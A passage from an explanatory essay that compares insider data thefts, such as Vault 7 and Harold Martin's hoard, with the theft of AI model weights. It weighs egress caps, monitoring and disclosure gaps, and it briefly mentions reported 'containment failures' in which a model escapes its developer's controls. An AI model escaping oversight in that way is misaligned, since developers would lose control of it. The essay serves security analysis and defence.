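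Weights also differ from most of the data in these thefts because a partial copy is worth very little. Thieves can still use half of a company's emails or medical records to embarrass it or demand a ransom, but half of a model's weights won't produce useful answers. A developer that interrupts a theft at 50 per cent therefore prevents most of the harm, whereas Change Healthcare would still have had a serious breach. The corporate cases show that terabytes can leave a network without anyone stopping them, but late detection could probably help a developer more than it would have helped these companies.

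### Terabytes that insiders took

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing Vault 7, a collection of the CIA's secret hacking tools. An internal CIA task force concluded that an employee had taken between 180 GB and 34 TB in the spring of 2016. The lower figure is less than a tenth of the size of a 2 TB model, and the upper figure is 17 times its size.

The range is so wide because the system didn't keep detailed enough records of what its users did. The task force also found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable storage. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software developer, of the theft. According to prosecutors, Schulte secretly restored administrator rights that managers had taken away, then copied backup files.

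Schulte took the files from a network with no connection to the internet, so an egress cap would not have stopped him. The isolation that makes remote theft so hard didn't stop someone with administrator access inside the building. But the system was also badly monitored. Requiring a second person to approve access to the backups, or blocking external drives, might have prevented the theft.

Harold Martin took more data over a much longer period. He worked for the NSA and other agencies through a series of private contractors, and took documents and digital files home for about two decades. When FBI agents searched his home in August 2016, they seized boxes of paper and storage devices that held about 50 TB. Prosecutors hadn't established how much of the digital material was secret. Martin pleaded guilty in 2019 to keeping national defence information and received a nine-year sentence. Prosecutors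 didn't prove that he had given any of the material to anyone else.

Martin's hoard is good evidence that a person can take many terabytes through a guarded exit over repeated trips. It is weaker evidence about stealing weights, because that requires a complete copy of one model before it becomes obsolete. Martin could take whatever was available over the years and didn't need a complete set of any particular files.

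Both agencies used the kind of secure rooms on which the SL5 task force bases its physical rules. Their losses are a reason to pay attention to how strictly staff apply those rules. A ban on personal devices or a requirement for two people in the room is of little use if a trusted employee can routinely ignore it.

### Thefts that nobody has reported

The CIA learned of its loss only because WikiLeaks announced it. If the thief had given the files to a foreign government instead, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". An AI developer could also remain unaware that its weights had been stolen if the thief never made the theft public.

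Companies that discover a break-in don't always make it public. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 forum breach, but outsiders learned of it only in 2024. According to KQED, no US law in force requires AI companies to publicly disclose containment failures, in which a model escapes its developer's controls. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that have disclosed any, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had some too. A theft of weights could also stay private if it involved no customers' personal data.

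The public record therefore contains too many thieves who wanted money or attention and too few who wanted secrecy. Nobody has published how many hackers and employees tried to take large files and failed, so the cases can't be used to calculate which group succeeds more often. No public case involves a thief trying to get terabytes of weights past a strict egress cap in a closely monitored AI data centre.
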